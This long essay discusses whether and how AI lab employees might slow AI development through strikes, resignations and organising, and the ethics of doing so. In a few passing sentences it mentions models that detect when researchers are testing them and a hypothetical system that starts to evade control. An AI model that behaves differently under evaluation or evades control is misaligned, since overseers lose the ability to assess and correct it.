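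The team could also save its influence for a crisis. Waiting makes sense if managers will listen more when the danger is obvious, but it makes less sense if AI is about to take over much of the team's work, because the team may lose its influence before using it. The team also has less reason to wait if it has few quiet successes to lose, as seems to have been true of Leike's team by the end.

### Executives who want the pressure

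Some executives may not mind the pressure, which is partly why Astral Codex Ten recommends organising even to employees who trust their leaders. An executive who wants to delay a model, for example, may face investors who want it released. If his best engineers refuse to work on it, he can tell the investors he has no choice. In that case, staff could gain influence by threatening to strike.

Altman and Dario Amodei have both said they want to pace AI development alongside their rivals, so they could plausibly welcome staff pressure to slow down. But the July petition that some executives endorsed made a request to the government, and executives would find it harder to welcome a demand that limits their own choices. They also can't encourage staff too openly, because that could turn a labour dispute into an illegal agreement between companies.

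Stated agreement reveals little about which kind of executive staff are dealing with. OpenAI's research leaders said they strongly agreed with the dismissed researchers' recommendations, but Mowshowitz points out that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. He would look for steps that require OpenAI to give something up, and considers the rules on contact with outside organisations a key early test. Apollo's agreement provides a partial answer, and its limits are rather restrictive. A rule that let any employee speak privately to an assessor about safety would be much stronger evidence that the recommendations are welcome.

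The managers whom safety staff deal with every day may also not share the chief executive's goodwill. The head of security worries about leaks, and the head of product worries about the release date. Either could exclude a safety researcher from a project without consulting the chief executive, so even a staff group on good terms with the chief executive would need written guarantees of access.

### Hiring

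Labs could also respond to pressure by changing whom they recruit. Managers who expect safety-minded applicants to strike may quietly prefer other candidates. Nobody would lose a job, so the change would attract less attention than the October dismissals, but it could affect the workforce much more.

The labs are growing fast enough that selective hiring could quickly reduce the share of staff willing to join a refusal over safety. OpenAI reportedly planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 people in 2026. Suppose it does, that nobody leaves, and that 20% of the original staff, or 900 people, would join a refusal. If the company hires 3,500 people without regard to their views, the share stays at 20%. If it screens out half of the likely strikers, the share falls to about 16%, and if it screens out all of them, to about 11%. If the same shares apply among researchers, screening out all likely strikers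 cuts the loss from a refusal from 10.6% to 5.8% in the earlier model of research output (with *a* at 0.5).

Labs could easily screen out applicants who seem likely to join collective action. The July petition's public list has hundreds of names, and many applicants have written about AI risk online. Interviewers could also ask whether candidates would work on any project the company assigned. US labour law forbids employers to reject applicants for union activity, but rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason.

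A lab would struggle to screen out only people who might strike, because managers can't easily tell them from people who would notice dangers and just say so in meetings. The lab needs people who speak up in this way to test its models and meet its legal duties. Applicants who expected screening might also hide their views, so managers would know less about what their staff thought. A lab could instead buy more of its safety work from outside firms, whose contracts it can let lapse.

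Competition for talent discourages screening because, as Wiblin points out, a company that people see as the villain finds it harder to hire. OpenAI recruited Korbak and Balesni even though they had publicly called for limits on how developers design models. Its co-founder John Schulman, who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. A lab with a reputation for punishing safety staff could lose more people like him to a rival.

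This competition protects safety-minded researchers better than it protects their influence across the industry. If they all move to the lab that treats them best, they may find good jobs but leave the most reckless labs with hardly anyone inclined to object. Any refusal to work would then slow the careful lab, where slowing down is least needed.

No lab is publicly known to have rejected an applicant for fear that they might strike. Daniel Ziegler's career seems to have survived his signing the Right to Warn letter, which did not threaten a stoppage. A fairer test would compare the later job offers of people who had joined a stoppage with those of equally qualified colleagues who kept working. Nobody can make this comparison until a group of lab employees has stopped work.

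## Campaigns urging staff to quit, and the case for staying

Some outside campaigners ask lab employees to resign, and others ask them to press their employers for a pause. Many people who share the campaigners' fears think a worried researcher can do more good by staying. The debate became much more prominent in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and told a very large audience why.

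### Appeals, protests and hunger strikes

The bluntest appeal is a forum post, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, written after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. The author asked staff at Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies to quit at once, supplied a resignation email to copy, and offered to help them find other work. Nobody in the replies reported resigning. One reader, who put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50%, nonetheless advised staff to stay. Another pointed out that people rarely respond well to being told they secretly agree and are deceiving themselves. The author then suggested a strike and a union instead.

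PauseAI, a campaign founded in 2023, mainly wants governments to agree on a treaty. Its supporters leaflet and protest peacefully, sometimes outside the labs. In February 2024 they joined a few dozen people at OpenAI's entrance in San Francisco as staff were going home, and in June 2025 they staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind over the safety information it had published about a new model. The protesters wanted the companies to change their policies, so resignations would be a poor measure of their success.

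Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and its members have broken the law to publicize this goal. According to The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development*, the group's founder, Guido Reichstadter, was awaiting trial for chaining shut the doors of OpenAI's headquarters. A blockade can keep employees out of the office for a morning, but it doesn't give them a reason to stop work afterwards.

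In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam to join him on the third day. Dazed interviewed them there. Trazzi later stopped on medical advice, according to Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind*.

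Trazzi called on DeepMind's employees and managers to do everything they could to stop the race. He specifically demanded that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, publicly promise that DeepMind would halt if the other leading companies did too. Reichstadter made a similar conditional demand of Anthropic, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). Critics thought such a promise would achieve little because the other companies would never all agree. Supporters thought this made the demand clever, since Hassabis could accept it while giving up almost nothing, and several such promises might add up to an agreement.

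Hassabis told an interviewer in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined. That is close to what Trazzi had asked for, but there is no evidence that the hunger strike prompted his statement. The same month, Trazzi (2026) wrote in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* that DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally. Employees risk little by sympathizing in private, however, and there is no public record of anyone leaving either company because of the hunger strikes.

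### Threats against lab staff

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a man who had been involved with Stop AI allegedly threatened OpenAI employees. The company advised staff to take off their badges and avoid wearing its logo outside. Stop AI said that the man had left the group and that it was committed to non-violence. In April 2026 police arrested another man, accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. PauseAI condemned the attack.

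These incidents probably made it harder for peaceful campaigners to reach staff, though nobody has measured the effect. An employee whose security team has told her to hide her badge has good reason to avoid a stranger with a leaflet, and a sympathetic employee may not want colleagues to see her talking to a campaigner. The threats evidently didn't discredit the warning, since the public paid more attention to it in September 2026 than ever before. But the person giving the warning then was an insider, whom people were unlikely to confuse with the men accused of violence.

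### What Coxon said and gave up

Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain, spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, according to CTech. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry.

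Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but express fear in private. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated his thread in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. Coxon also said in the thread that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between US labs to pace development more feasible. He thought that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

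He asked whether other researchers should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which people can do without leaving. He didn't tell them to resign.

Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop*, but he expected companies under pressure to cut corners. He called Anthropic's safety efforts sincere in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, relayed by Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together.

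The lack of evidence in his post drew criticism. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that the researcher had named no dangerous project, shared no documents and proposed no legislation, so the public and regulators had little to act on. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the resulting fear would lead to terrible policy. They are right that outsiders couldn't check much of what he said. But he did suggest pacing agreements and a temporary ban, and someone who publishes internal documents can expect a lawsuit. If he had seen no misconduct at Anthropic, he may also have had no such documents to publish. Forlini adds that a post without much detail may encourage other researchers to speak, because they won't feel they have to prove a case first.

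Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He told Axios that employees receive no equity until they have worked there for six months, so he left without any. Forlini took this as a sign of sincerity, and it does make the warning hard to dismiss as a way to raise Anthropic's value before its stock market listing.

The size of his grant isn't public. If it had been worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years, waiting two more months would have earned him $500,000. The other $3.5 million would have required years of further work, so saying he gave up $4 million would be misleading. He also still owned equity in OpenAI, which a slowdown would probably make less valuable, so his warning went against his financial interest there too.

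### The audience, and what followed

By 10 September Coxon's post had more than 150 million views. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post announcing his resignation from Anthropic drew roughly 1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. One user can view a post several times, but differences this large surely reflect real differences in how many people saw the posts.

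Colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger said that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". These statements are the clearest result of the resignation, because the three researchers were responding directly to it. They also made it difficult to portray Coxon as one disgruntled employee.

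Coxon's influence on politicians is less certain. Within about two days of his post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. The timing suggests that the post influenced both statements. But it can't have prompted Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, because on 9 September The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was already describing the legislation as recently proposed. OpenAI's leaders had also issued warnings a few days before Coxon did, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

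The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff appeared two days after the resignation, though employees inside the labs had been meeting since July. Amodei's essay on slowing down came out two days after that. The resignation may have hastened both. No lab employee appears to have publicly named Coxon's post as their reason for quitting.

Lichtenberg attributes much of the attention to timing. By September most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, so people were more willing to believe the worst of AI companies than they had been when Hinton or Leike resigned. He also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so 150 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right.

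An employee who resigns publicly is unlikely to reach a similar audience. The median figure for the three posts is Leike's 6.1 million, and even that may be optimistic for someone less senior. Journalists will also find each further resignation less surprising.

### Reasons to quit

The simplest reason to quit is that people shouldn't help build something they think may kill everyone. This applies most directly to capabilities researchers. Safety researchers can reply that their work reduces the danger, but some of it, such as training models on human feedback, has also made chatbots easier to sell. Some critics also think a lab's safety team falsely reassures the public that the danger is under control.

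For people who hold this view as a moral principle, it doesn't matter whether the lab can replace them. An engineer who refuses to work on nerve gas doesn't need to show that her refusal will reduce the supply. But someone who wants her resignation to slow AI needs to ask what will happen after she leaves.

Supporters of quitting also argue that people believe a warning more readily when the speaker has given something up to make it. Coxon's case gives this some support, since reporters repeatedly mentioned his equity. But a sacrifice may make a speaker more believable without bringing a large audience. Sharma also gave up a senior job at Anthropic, and his warning reached far fewer people than Coxon's.

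Resigning can also free people to say what they think. Employees generally need their company's permission to give interviews. In an online discussion in 2025, a Google DeepMind researcher said that people who made inflammatory statements to the media would probably lose that permission. The researcher also said they would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees publicly called for all the labs, including their own, to shut down. Pacing the Frontier got more than a thousand signatures a year later, but for a much milder request.

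Hubinger's reply to Coxon weakens this argument for quitting, because he said much the same thing under his own name while still leading a team at Anthropic. His presence there arguably made the warning more alarming. A junior employee, or someone at a less tolerant lab, might not be able to do the same safely, especially since OpenAI's October dismissals.

### Who takes the empty post

The reader who advised staff to stay raised the most common objection to quitting, which is that a replacement would probably be almost as good at capabilities research but would care far less about the danger.

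Suppose a capabilities researcher leaves, her post stays empty for three months, and her replacement is 90% as productive. The lab then loses 32.5% of the work she would have done in the first year, and 10% in each later year. These figures are invented, but if they are roughly right, one resignation does very little to slow the lab.

However, this objection depends on the lab having a fixed number of posts to fill. The frontier labs have been growing so fast that many of them would presumably hire any excellent researcher they could find. In that case the lab would have hired the replacement anyway, and the departure leaves it with one researcher fewer. If the replacement comes from a rival lab, the rival loses a researcher, so the industry as a whole still has one fewer.

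How much the replacement's attitude matters depends on the job. Someone who decides whether a model has passed a safety test can prevent harm by being careful, and a careless successor could be dangerous. A researcher who makes pretraining 2% more efficient may have few such chances, because the result is much the same whether or not she worries about it. The objection is therefore strongest for safety staff and for managers who control what gets built. It is weakest for most capabilities researchers, the people the campaigners would most like to see leave.

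The replaceability argument for staying is also hard to reconcile with the hope that staff could slow a lab by striking. If the company can replace a researcher within months with somebody nearly as good, her threat to stop work puts little pressure on it. People who want to stay and organise can answer that a lab can easily replace one researcher but not three hundred at once. That is reasonable, but staying to organise then makes sense only if there is a fair chance that the three hundred will eventually act.

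### Staying until it matters

A researcher who resigns will soon lose track of what the lab is doing. She can't see the next model before its release, question a colleague's plan or join a strike. Coxon's resignation means that any future strike would have one fewer pretraining researcher, but he gained an audience he could hardly have reached from inside. Former employees can regain limited access by joining an outside evaluator such as METR.

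Staff who stay also hope to be useful in a crisis. If a system started to evade control, they might refuse to run it, preserve records of what it had done, or explain the danger to officials. A few well-placed people could do much of this, so the argument supports keeping some worried staff at every lab, but not filling every post with a worried researcher.

Employees may also find it hard to know when the crisis has come. Companies restrict their most sensitive information to a small group, so an ordinary researcher may learn of a dangerous result only after the company has made its decisions. An employee who raises the alarm publicly will probably lose her access, which gives her a reason to save the warning for something worse. Each new model may be only slightly more alarming than the last, and the shares that vest every month give her a financial reason to keep waiting.

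Suppose an employee thinks there is a 30% chance that a crisis will come while she still has some influence, a 50% chance that she would recognise it in time, and a 50% chance that she would then act. Her chance of acting in time is 7.5%. If waiting for the crisis were her only reason to stay, acting then would have to do more than 13 times as much good as resigning publicly now. She may have other reasons to stay, such as useful safety research, but those apply whether or not a crisis comes.

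People sometimes leave when they think a limit has been passed. Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI over its Pentagon agreement, and Sofia Liguori stopped work at Google DeepMind the day after it announced a similar contract. Both reacted to a public event with a clear date, which is much easier to recognise than a gradual loss of control. Coxon, who had no such event to react to, told Axios he left because of the combination of competitive pressure and models that were becoming harder to monitor, including some that could detect when researchers were testing them.

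People can therefore act on a plan to "stay until it matters", but probably not if they wait for an unmistakable moment. A researcher could write down in advance which events would make her leave, give a copy to a friend outside the company, and choose a date to review it. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to weaken its promise to pause would have been a clear trigger for anyone who had joined because of that promise. A pledge to resign over a red line works similarly, except that colleagues make it together.

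### Leaving one at a time or together

In one week in February 2026, at least four senior people left or announced that they were leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that their exact reasons varied. They shared no demand that a company could meet to keep them. When Sharma left Anthropic, the company thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety, according to CNN (2026). A company can easily play down one departure like this, but would find it much harder to play down a hundred resignations with the same statement.

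A joint resignation would also disrupt the work more than the same number of separate departures. Suppose a team of 60 can manage with 50, and the lab needs three months to fill each vacancy. If two people leave every month for a year, about six posts are empty at any time and the work carries on. If the same 24 people leave on one day, the team falls to 36 and probably has to stop something important. The lab loses 72 person-months of work in both cases, but in the second it loses them within three months. It might also need longer than three months to fill 24 posts, because fewer people would be left to interview and train recruits.

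A group can also threaten to resign and then stay if the company meets its demands, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Resignations spread over time keep the issue in the news longer, but they give the employer time to adjust, and the people most likely to join a larger action gradually leave.

Some employees' decision to quit depends on whether others would leave too. In the 2025 discussion, an Anthropic capabilities researcher supported a worldwide moratorium on capabilities progress but thought that working at Anthropic was probably good on balance, because it gave the company more influence. The researcher would probably have quit if large numbers of people at other labs had felt the same way, but didn't believe they did. Credible evidence about staff at other labs might persuade such a person, but an appeal to individual conscience is unlikely to.

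Leaving together doesn't necessarily slow AI, though. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, presenting it as the more safety-minded of the two (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Five years later, Coxon accused Anthropic of racing. The founders may have made the industry safer in other ways, but they also added another lab to the race. A group that resigned to slow AI would need to agree on what its members would do next.

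### Help from Psst

People organising lab employees recommend that anyone thinking of quitting or reporting something talk to Psst, a non-profit that gives tech workers free, confidential legal advice. Psst also offers strategic and media advice, which could help someone who wants their resignation to get attention. A lawyer might suggest an option the employee hadn't considered, such as threatening to leave unless the company makes a particular change.

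In January 2025 Psst launched the Safe, an encrypted online deposit box where employees can describe a concern. They can ask to speak to a lawyer immediately, or ask the lawyers to act only if somebody else reports something similar. If someone does, and both people agree, Psst can put them in touch to discuss the issue and perhaps start a lawsuit, TIME reports. As with a conditional pledge, employees don't have to act alone, but the Safe requires only one other person with a similar concern, and nobody has to promise to stop work.

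It could be especially useful at a company where each employee sees only part of a project. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reports that tech companies increasingly divide up information this way. Two people who each have a vague worry may together have enough evidence for a specific complaint, which critics said Coxon's post lacked.

Legal advice is also valuable before a departing employee signs anything. OpenAI's old exit agreements, for example, prohibited even criticism based on public facts (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). A lawyer can tell an employee whether she has to sign, what she would lose by refusing, and which details she can safely make public.

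According to AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, Psst accepts current and former tech workers from any country and can sometimes pay for legal representation, security and living expenses during proceedings. Psst doesn't accept large dumps of documents. It refers individual employment disputes to other lawyers, so a researcher who only wants to know whether she could keep her shares or her visa may end up with a different lawyer. Psst advises people to contact it from a personal phone or computer, never one owned by their employer.

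## Whether lab staff have any right to set the pace

Jacob Coxon didn't need permission to leave Anthropic or to tell the public why. If a few hundred of his colleagues had stopped work until the company agreed to slow down, they would have been trying to settle something that affects billions of people who had no say in it. Arguments about whether employees may do this often fail to distinguish between a right to refuse work they think is wrong, a right to persuade others to refuse it, and a right to decide how fast a technology develops.

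### Refusing, persuading and deciding

Medicine has the best-known right to refuse. British law has let doctors decline to take part in abortions since 1967, unless the woman's life is at risk or she faces grave permanent injury. A doctor who declines doesn't have to prove that abortion is wrong. But she can't decide whether the hospital offers abortions, and her regulator expects her to tell the patient that they have a right to see another doctor.

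An engineer who won't help train a larger model has a similar moral claim, though the law protects her much less. She may also explain her reasons to colleagues and ask them to join her, since they are free to say no.

If three hundred lab employees refuse to work on the next model and it arrives six months late, they have affected the pace of AI without claiming any authority over it, much as customers affect a company when they stop buying. They do claim some authority if they say they will return only when the company agrees to slow down. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished conscientious refusal, in which a person may simply want no part in something, from civil disobedience, which addresses the public and aims to change a law or policy. A strike to slow AI may be lawful, but its purpose is closer to that of civil disobedience, so the strikers owe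 other people a justification beyond their own consciences.

A right to refuse work also can't establish a right to set the pace, because people who disagree about the pace all have it. Engineers who think a pause would be disastrous have the right to refuse to work for a lab that pauses. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, though for other reasons. If refusing gave people authority over the pace, both supporters and opponents of a pause would have that authority.

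### Nobody elected the staff, or the executives

When Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one," and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions, according to Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026). Nobody elected the researchers either, and voters can't remove them. Anthropic's stock market listing also made hundreds of employees worth more than $100 million each, according to Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026).

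In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, argues that companies that profit from AI shouldn't be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts. The same objection applies to employees who own a large part of those companies. Because shareholders usually gain from speed, employees' wealth gives little reason to doubt the sincerity of those who strike for a slowdown. It is a good reason, though, not to give the whole workforce lasting power over the pace.

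Defenders of staff action reply that the present arrangement, in which executives decide, is no more democratic. Altman recently said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people having agency. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. According to The Next Web, Coxon had similarly argued when he resigned that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such powerful AI. If executives may make the decision anyway, it is hard to fault the employees who have to carry it out for objecting.

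The Townhall columnist thinks executives are accountable enough, because the free market punishes bad risks and governments regulate the effects of what companies build. However, a market punishes a company only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the harm is everyone's death. Staff are also part of the market. A company that can't find people willing to build a product learns something about it, just as it would if nobody wanted to buy it. This argument is strongest when employees decide separately, because joint refusal by scarce specialists looks more like a cartel.

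Staff can also see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can, according to Andrias, and Brookings adds that they know which fixes might work and which would backfire. The public therefore has a strong reason to listen to them. But even someone who knew exactly how dangerous a model is couldn't determine from that alone how much danger is worth accepting in exchange for a cancer treatment, and researchers also disagree about the danger.

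Brookings suggests letting employees elect a board member, or setting up a works council, a body of staff representatives that managers in some countries have to consult. Either would let researchers use what they know without giving them a veto.

### Benefits delayed and risks imposed

A slowdown would also hurt people outside the labs. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress think tank, warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that policymakers shouldn't take slowing AI lightly, because AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. They still want the US to prepare for the possibility that it will need to slow down.

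Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that people could keep using today's models during a slowdown, and that researchers have barely begun to exploit them. So patients would lose only what more capable models would have added, but that could still be a lot.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next generation of AI would save a million lives a year and that a refusal delays it by six months. The delay would then lead to 500,000 deaths. With about eight billion people alive, it would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points. Somebody who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% will probably think a useful delay could easily do that. People who think the danger is imaginary will see no benefit to justify the deaths, and they can fairly ask why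 the researchers' estimate should count for more than a patient's.

Defenders can answer that the patient isn't entitled to an unwilling engineer's help in inventing a medicine. A lab that builds something that might kill everyone endangers people who never agreed to it, whereas an engineer who stays at home takes away nothing they already had. This reply is convincing for one engineer or a short stoppage, but it is weaker if the stoppage lets a more reckless developer take the lead, because the strikers have then also changed the risks everyone faces.

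US officials say this would happen. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, according to Axios. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. President Trump told reporters that month that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). China has offered little reassurance. Its foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by warning against fearmongering and "vicious competition".

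If the officials are right, a few thousand employees would be imposing a strategic defeat on a whole country. This is a serious objection to a long stoppage, but a stoppage shorter than the American labs' lead wouldn't put China ahead.

American officials also disagree. David Sacks, a White House adviser, told the labs they were free to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), which cites NPR. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Staff who stopped work would therefore be going against the president's stated wishes, but they would not be breaking a law that requires anyone to continue.

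### What justifies a strike

Philosophers usually defend the right to strike on behalf of people with much less power than an AI researcher. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch argues in *A Radical Defense of the Right to Strike* (Jacobin, 2018) that workers may strike because it is one of their best means of resisting oppression. In his account, workers can leave a particular employer, but most can't live without working for somebody, so employers can exploit them and managers can order them about. This describes a warehouse worker far better than a researcher with enough money to retire.

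But lab staff also need the theory to justify less. The hard problem for Gourevitch is that most strikers can't win without coercive tactics, such as mass pickets, that interfere with other people's liberties. Tribune's *The Only Effective Strike Is a Disruptive Strike* (2023) explains that strikers have to prevent the company from using replacements or stop the work another way, such as by occupying the building. Researchers whom the company can't replace can stop the work just by staying at home, which doesn't interfere with anyone else's property or freedom of movement.

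The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's argument in *Private Government* (2017) fits the labs better. She describes most American workplaces as private governments, meaning that managers can give orders and punish disobedience while treating their reasons as none of the workers' business. Even a well-treated employee then lacks what Anderson calls republican freedom, which is freedom from anyone's arbitrary and unaccountable will. The lifetime ban on criticism in Google DeepMind's contracts is a good example of what she means. Umbers's *Workplace Domination and Labor Unions* similarly concludes that workers need rights to unionise and take industrial action to protect themselves from domination.

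These arguments support giving staff a say in how their company treats them, including whether it may order them to do work they believe could kill people, but not a say over everybody else. If employees controlled the pace of AI, the public would depend on the decisions of several thousand people it couldn't remove, instead of a few dozen. That might be safer, because more people would have to agree before a company took a great risk, but the public would still have no control.

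Doctors' strikes are a useful comparison because much of the harm falls on patients. Strikes by doctors and other health workers in England from late 2022 led hospitals to postpone more than a million appointments. The usual defence is that the strikers give notice and keep emergency services running, and that patients eventually benefit if better pay persuades doctors to stay. A review of doctors' strikes from 1976 to 2003 found that deaths stayed level or fell, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which carry their own risks.

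A strike at an AI lab would do less immediate harm than a doctors' strike, because no one yet depends on the models it would delay. But it would be harder to justify in one respect, because its purpose would be to cause delay, which is only a side effect of a doctors' pay dispute. Lab staff could still copy the doctors' practice of emergency cover by keeping enough people at work to monitor the models already running and protect them from theft. Abandoning those jobs might create the danger they were protesting about.

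### What the public thinks about the pace

Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026. A majority in each thought AI was moving too fast, or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

| Poll | Date | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | Whether the use of AI in the US "is moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace" | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | What US companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development" | 43% slow down, 12% stop |
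| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Which view of AI companies came closest to respondents' own, including that they "should slow down developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | 47% slow down, 30% stop, both until that evaluation |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right | 64% too fast |
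| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly |

Support seems to depend heavily on how the question is worded. Support for slowing or stopping was 22 percentage points higher in the Quinnipiac poll than in the CBS poll a week earlier. Quinnipiac gave respondents a reason for the slowdown and told them when it would end, which may have made them more willing to accept it, although the polls also differed in other ways.

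Support also varies by party. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats but 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, so some people evidently dislike the pace without wanting companies to change it.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most respondents thought the US must develop AI faster than China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

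These results weaken the complaint that staff who want a slowdown are unrepresentative. Those staff are probably closer to public opinion on this subject than the president is. But none of the five questions asked whether AI researchers should bring about a slowdown by refusing to work. Respondents to the CBS poll wanted companies and government to share responsibility. They may not have much faith in politicians, though. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

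### Acting to obtain a public decision

A middle position is that staff may stop work to get a public authority to decide on the pace of AI, but may not replace a public decision with their own. The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, draws a roughly similar line. As the Evatt Foundation's *The case for re-evaluation* explains, it doesn't protect purely political strikes, which critics see as disrupting democracy. But it accepts that workers may protest against social and economic policies that affect them.

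Some defenders of strikes consider them good for democracy. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, argues that strikes draw attention to workers' needs and that governments that restrict strikes risk becoming less responsive. Saunders (2022) is more doubtful, arguing in *Why Strike Ballots are Undemocratic* that restrictions on strikes may be unjust without making a country less democratic.

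American labour law is a good example of strikers obtaining a public decision. In a Yale Law Journal essay, Reddy counts strikes among the reasons it was enacted. The strikers applied pressure, but Congress wrote the law, and voters could replace the members who had supported it.

A short stoppage at an AI lab could leave the public to decide whether the lab should build a more powerful model. If voters decided a few months later that they wanted it, the lab could still build it. Voters couldn't reverse the decision if the lab had already built the model and lost control of it. But the longer a stoppage lasts, the more the strikers are making the decision themselves. If they promised to stay out until Congress acted and Congress did nothing, they would have imposed an indefinite pause.

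The middle position is harder to apply when the government has refused to act. Trump has clearly rejected a slowdown, and Kornbluh reports that he later said the US opposes "anything to control" AI. An elected president's refusal deserves some weight. But Congress hasn't voted on a pause, and an administration adviser has said that companies may slow down if they choose. Staff who pressed their employers to slow down would be asking for something the government allows. Wiblin adds a practical argument for such pressure, that events are moving so fast there often won't be time to wait for legislation.

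If Congress debated a pause and voted it down, staff could still resign and try to change people's minds. A strike to force a pause anyway would override a public decision. Someone who expects a catastrophe might strike regardless, and with stakes this high it is hard to say that she would always be wrong. She should at least admit that she is overruling the public and not claim to speak for it. She should also ask whether she would accept the same tactic from engineers who struck to make their lab go faster because they believed, just as sincerely, that a Chinese lead would be catastrophic.

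Staff have a much better case when their employer is preventing a public decision. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. Wiblin says that Anthropic quietly circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could halt the training of a model only by proving to a court in Washington that there was an imminent risk, and would have to prove it again after 45 days. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans. If these accounts are right, employees could demand that their companies stop such lobbying, which would give the public more control over the pace.

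Most of the people at risk also can't vote in US elections, because they live in other countries. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political scientist Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Tang, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the labs and national governments. Strikers could promise to return to work once such an assembly had reached a decision. The assembly would have no legal power over the labs, but it would give people outside the US a voice, and strikers wouldn't have to rely on their own judgement about when to end the strike.

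The legitimacy of an action would depend greatly on its details. Suppose capabilities researchers at two labs announce a six-week stoppage and publish their reasons and their equity holdings. They ask their companies only to stop lobbying against independent audits and to let evaluators see models during training. They keep monitoring and security running, and promise to return early if Congress votes on an audit bill, whichever way the vote goes. Someone who thinks they are wrong about AI could still accept this as fair pressure. A stoppage would be much harder to accept if it had no end date and the participants kept their demands private and would return only when they themselves considered AI safe.

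These limits would make the strike easier to defeat. A company can wait out six weeks, and strikers who promised to respect a vote might lose it. They would then have to resign or go back to work on something they still thought was dangerous.
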